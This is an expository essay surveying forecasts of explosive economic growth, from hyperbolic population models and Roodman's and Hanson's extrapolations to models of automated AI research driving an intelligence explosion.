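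Even if the Malthusian claim is right, a level population shows only that output was level. *Using the Malthusian model to measure technology* warns that support for the model doesn't make every population figure a good measure of technology. In Ashraf and Galor's equations, population depends on technology multiplied by land. If drought or worn-out soil made the land 30% less productive while farmers improved their methods by 43%, the same number of people would live there on the same income, and the population record would not show the improvement.

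Many ideas also have little effect on the food supply. The number of settlements in north-central China fell sharply around 2000 BC and was still far below its peak in 500 BC, yet during those centuries people in the region cast bronze, built palaces and developed writing. This is a fair answer to Kremer's complaint that theories of stagnation dismiss the periods that produced great inventions. But it does little to help his own theory, because technology in his model means the ability to support more people, which should have been rising ever faster.

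## Extending the historical record into forecasts of explosive growth

In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot extended their population curve until it reached infinity, on Friday, 13 November 2026. The exact date was a joke, but the curve also implied a growth rate for every year before it. Under hyperbolic growth,

growth rate = 1 / (b × years left until infinity)

Their growth exponent, b, was almost exactly 1, so their curve implied population growth of about 1.7% a year in 1968, nearly 4% in 2000 and 10% in late 2016. According to Roodman's essay for Open Philanthropy, world population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, slightly above the curve, and has since fallen by half.

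The projection failed because richer people chose to have fewer children, which broke the link between output and population. Output growth kept accelerating for a little longer. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the time of Christ. The first took 1,000 years, and the next seven took about 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975, and doublings have since taken 20 years or more.

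Forecasters who still take the long-run trend seriously argue that output doesn't have to slow down with population if machines can do people's work. A factory can build more computers in much less than the twenty years a person takes to grow up. AI Impacts notes that doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in fertility, unless machine intelligence can replace human labour.

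### Roodman's singularity dates

Starting from world output in 2019, Roodman's fitted model gives a median date of 2047 for the singularity, the point at which output becomes infinite, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. In the model, the probability that output never becomes infinite is 1 in 10^69. Starting from 10,000 BC instead, the model gives a median date of 1527.

These figures are much more precise than the evidence allows. With an exponent of 0.55 and 28 years left, the equation implies output growth of about 6.5% in 2019. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) puts average growth over the previous twenty years at about 3.5%. Restarting the same equation at 3.5%, without random shocks, moves the singularity to about 2071. Davidson's own adjustment for recent growth delays explosive growth, which he defines as more than 30% a year, by about 40 years.

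Roodman doesn't expect infinite output either. He thinks the infinity shows that the model stops being accurate at some point, perhaps because it ignores the time people need to adopt an innovation. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds such a delay to a similar equation for AI software and finds that any fixed delay between making an improvement and using it prevents capability from reaching infinity. Growth can still be faster than exponential. With the paper's illustrative figures, the logarithm of capability eventually grows by about 39% over each delay period.

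Roodman's model also omits natural resources. When he added resources that growth uses up, the simulated take-off exhausted them and output collapsed. He therefore treats the model as evidence that the economy is unstable and could grow or shrink dramatically, rather than as a forecast of a particular year. Christiano also distrusts the model's dates and probabilities, because it treats successive shocks as unrelated.

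Better data would not remove all the uncertainty. Li and colleagues show that in their model, predictions of the remaining time don't improve in relative accuracy as the singularity approaches, even for an observer who knows every parameter. If the growth exponent is known to be positive but could be very close to zero, the average waiting time is infinite. This matters for the historical record because Garfinkel's estimate of the exponent before 1700 was compatible with zero.

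### Hanson's next growth mode

Hanson's growth modes lead to a forecast with a different shape but an equally dramatic result. In the three-mode version he prefers, output in the industrial mode doubles every 6.3 years, or 329 weeks. To estimate how fast a new mode might be, he assumes that it will speed up growth by about as much as one of the earlier changes did:

| Earlier change | Approximate speed-up | Next doubling time |
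|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains to hunting | 150-fold | 2.1 weeks |
| Hunting to farming | 250-fold | 1.3 weeks |
| Farming to industry | 140-fold | 2.3 weeks |

Large errors in the farming-era figures would not change these forecasts much. If farming economies doubled every 1,700 years instead of every 909, the values in the last two rows would become about 2.5 and 1.2 weeks.

How Hanson divides history matters much more. In his four-mode version, which splits modern growth into two modes, the same method gives possible doubling times for the next economy of 0.05 years (18 days), 0.1 years, 1 year or 4 years. He also has only three or four earlier changes to work from, and for one of them he compares the size of animal brains with the size of an economy.

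The timing is even less certain. If the industrial mode multiplies output by as much as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of measuring the length of a mode give dates from 2067 to 2120. When Hanson refitted the three-mode model using only data up to 1900, it predicted a 22-fold increase in output over the twentieth century. The actual increase was 37-fold. The prediction was too low mainly because the refitted model had the industrial mode taking over about forty years too late. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time was almost the same as in the original fit.

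Hanson says in the abstract to one version of the paper that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new growth mode within a century. Cold Takes calls his extrapolation a reasonable best guess, but sees no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern. Roodman points out that if they did follow one, an economy doubling every few weeks could start the next revolution within days, and the one after that even sooner. A series of jumps can therefore also lead to a singularity.

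### The chance of a third jump

In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel asks how likely the growth rate is to jump at least once more if it has already jumped twice, with farming and with industry. He thinks the probability should be above 50%, depending on what someone believed before looking at the record, but lower than the probability obtained by extending a hyperbolic trend.

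The rule of succession, a standard formula in probability, shows how such an estimate works. If every success rate seemed equally likely at first, the chance of another success after s successes in n attempts is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Suppose each era is an attempt that succeeds if it ends in a jump in growth. Foraging and farming both did, so the chance that the industrial era will too is 3/4. A more pessimistic prior, equivalent to having already seen two extra failures, gives 1/2. If the shift to farming doesn't count as a jump, there is only one success in one attempt, and the chance is 2/3.

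None of these figures says when the jump would happen. For that, the forecaster has to decide what counts as a chance for one. Let T be the number of chances so far, m the number between now and 2100, and n the number of past jumps. If every rate of jumping seemed equally likely at first, then

chance of a jump by 2100 = 1 − (T / (T + m))^(n + 1)

The table applies this formula to the years since 10,000 BC, using Roodman's output figures and assuming growth of 3% a year until any jump:

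| What counts as a chance | T | m | After two jumps | After one jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each year | 12,000 | 74 | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Each doubling of output | 16 | 3 | 40% | 29% |
| Each unit of output | 1 | about 8 | 99.9% | 99% |

In the last row, the unit is all the output produced since 10,000 BC. At 3% growth, the world would produce roughly eight times that much by 2100. Using output as the unit is close to Hanson's suggestion that the number of chances to discover a new growth mode is proportional to the size of the economy.

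Estimates of the chance of another jump, based on the same two past jumps, range from negligible to near certain depending on what is counted. Counting years seems wrong because both jumps fall in the last 12,000 of the two million years that Hanson covers. Counting units of output is also doubtful because about three quarters of all output since 10,000 BC has come since 1950, without a jump.

Doublings are a more reasonable choice, and Christiano thinks about acceleration in much the same way. But 40% is probably too high, because a count that starts in 10,000 BC includes the shift to farming but not the long period before it. Adding the roughly nine doublings that Hanson attributes to hunting lowers the figure to 29%. A prior that favours rare jumps would lower it further. A jump could also take growth only from 3% to 6% a year, which would be historic but far from explosive.

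The radiocarbon evidence affects which column to use. If farming and foraging populations grew at about the same long-run rate, as Zahid and colleagues argued, farming may not have permanently raised the growth rate, which leaves only one jump in that rate.

### The argument from AI research

A forecaster can also ignore the dates of past accelerations and ask what would happen if AI could do research. Davidson made an early, detailed version of this argument. In his account, falling birth rates broke Kremer's loop between people and ideas around 1880, and income per person in the leading economies has since grown by a fairly steady 2% a year. AI that could replace human workers would restore the loop, because people could spend extra output on more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

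The effect on growth is easiest to see in a fully automated economy. Output is then technology, A, multiplied by capital, K, which includes the machines that do all the work. If the economy invests a share s of output and a share δ of its capital wears out each year,

growth rate of capital = sA − δ

Suppose an economy invests a quarter of its output, loses 5% of its capital each year and produces 0.4 units of output per unit of capital, however much capital it has. Its capital then grows by 5% a year. If better technology doubles output per unit of capital, capital grows by 15% a year, and after another doubling by 35%. In today's economy, adding machines without adding workers brings smaller and smaller gains, so better technology doesn't speed up growth in this way.

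The calculation uses no prehistoric data, but it assumes full automation. Davidson discusses a model by Philippe Aghion and colleagues in which a few essential tasks that machines can't do hold back the whole economy. This is a serious objection to permanent explosive growth, but a weaker one to a temporary burst. Suppose every product requires the same mix of tasks, and machines can eventually do all of them except those that now take up 10% of people's working time. Moving everyone into the remaining tasks could still raise output tenfold, which equals almost nine years of growth at 30% a year.

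Other limits include regulation, slow experiments and shortages of materials. Davidson thought it less than 50% likely that such a limit would prevent growth of 30% a year. He put the chance of developing advanced enough AI by 2100 at more than 30%, and the chance that it would then cause explosive growth at more than a third, so the combined chance is above 10%. Elsewhere in the report he puts it at about 30%.

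Most economists Davidson cites were more sceptical. In a survey about growth to 2100, every expert thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average. But the survey didn't mention advanced AI or ask about extreme outcomes. William Nordhaus looked for signs of approaching explosive growth in US data up to 2014. Five of his seven tests found none, and the other two pointed to a date around 2100 at the earliest. Davidson took this as evidence against explosive growth before 2040, but not after that.

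### Growth models and measurements from 2025 and 2026

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) clarifies the required conditions using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily machines can replace workers. If the elasticity is below 1, adding machines can't sustain long-run growth without technology that makes workers more productive. If it is high enough above 1, adding machines can sustain growth without such technology, even if machines aren't perfect substitutes for people. Output still can't reach infinity, and electricity shortages or limits on chip design could slow AI down.

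Much of the recent debate is about AI software. In Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the loop runs from better AI systems to a larger automated research workforce, which then produces still better AI. With software quality A and research labour E, the underlying equation is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much more progress extra research labour brings, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. This is Kremer's general equation with AI labour in place of people. Under full automation, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of software quality is proportional to A^(λ−β). The growth exponent is λ − β, and progress accelerates if λ is larger than β.

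Li and colleagues take central estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β from Chan and colleagues, so the exponent is 0.39. These estimates come from data on AI research, not Bronze Age population. If software quality starts by doubling in 4.5 months, the equation reaches infinity after 19 months. Progress is ten times as fast as at the start after about 17 months, when a tenth of the 19 months remains. Chan and colleagues similarly estimate a tenfold acceleration within about a year and a half of full automation, if returns to research stay high and no other bottleneck appears.

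They stress that the data are limited. Progress could slow if experiments need ever more computing power, if some research tasks remain hard to automate, or if training runs take too long. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also argues that making AI researchers more capable isn't enough to sustain acceleration if their number stays fixed. Efficiency gains matter because they let the same computers run more AI researchers, which has the same effect as population growth.

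AI companies are already automating much of this work. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. Between March and August 2026, the share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. Li and colleagues report that by mid-August, OpenAI's coding agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday.

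But hours of running time don't show how much useful research the agents did. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains haven't yet reached the level needed for a software explosion, although newer systems are probably approaching it. Even if they reach it, world output may not accelerate as quickly as software progress, because building factories and supply chains and running physical experiments takes time.

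An early acceleration could also be hard to recognise. Suppose each software improvement raises capability by 10%, and the growth exponent is either 0 or 0.39. By Li and colleagues' approximation, an observer who knew the initial rate of improvement would need to see about 29 improvements to tell which exponent was correct with a 5% error rate. Capability would have risen about 16-fold by then.

In Christiano's example, an automated sector that doubles every year or two adds about 5 percentage points to total growth when it makes up 10% of the economy, and about 10 points one doubling later. At 1% of the economy, it would add only about half a point, which would be easy to miss in national accounts but not in data on that sector.

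### How much the revised record changes a forecast

Errors in the prehistoric record affect some parts of these forecasts much more than others:

| Part of the forecast | Use of prehistoric data | Effect if the data are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman's date of 2047 | Fitted to output since 10,000 BC | Less than five years in his robustness tests |
| Hanson's next doubling time | Compares growth in earlier eras | Still weeks if farming-era growth was half as fast |
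| Chance of a third jump | Counts farming as a jump | Falls from 40% to 29% by 2100, counting doublings |
| Davidson's loop from output to ideas | Uses the past as supporting evidence | Weaker support for the theory |
| Returns to AI research | None | None |

Roodman's predicted date changes little because it depends mostly on the contrast between ancient and modern growth. Davidson found that the model still gave a better than even chance of explosive growth by 2100 when he used only data from 1300 onwards. But a stable prediction can still be unreliable, and Davidson points out that there is much less reason to trust the model if growth was roughly constant from 5000 BC to 1600.

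The same result would also weaken one step in the argument from AI research. Davidson reasons that growth accelerated the last time output could produce more labour, so by default it should do so again. If farming populations went thousands of years without their growth speeding up, either this feedback loop was very weak or something else held it back. In a deliberately unfair test of the theory, Garfinkel imagines a larger Earth with today's population but only the technology of 10,000 BC. One version of Kremer's model predicts that its foragers would soon innovate faster than people do now. Most readers will doubt this prediction, which is a reason to doubt that the number of AI researchers alone would determine the pace of progress. But AI researchers would start with modern science, and people could copy them much faster than families can raise children.

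Garfinkel concludes that there is less reason to expect explosive growth than the hyperbolic trend suggests. He thinks the difference may not be large, since a history of two jumps also makes another one plausible. He gives little weight to extending a simple curve, because a recent increase in growth is often a one-off change, and extending the curve would wrongly project it forward as a trend.

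Christiano first said that Garfinkel's findings would be an important update for him, but the evidence changed his forecast very little. His view had been that, judging from history, growth "maybe, maybe not" would accelerate, and he thought he would still hold that view even if he accepted all of Garfinkel's points. He thinks history mainly shows that the future needn't resemble the last few decades, so he bases the rest of his forecast on current technology.

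Roodman mostly agrees with Christiano. He accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and that those episodes may all be in the past, but doubts that this alone should make a singularity seem less likely. He adds that giving even a small weight to his model makes the expected value of future output infinite. Since he agrees that infinite output is impossible, this is a weak argument for a high forecast, but it shows how much an average can depend on outcomes the model can't describe reliably.
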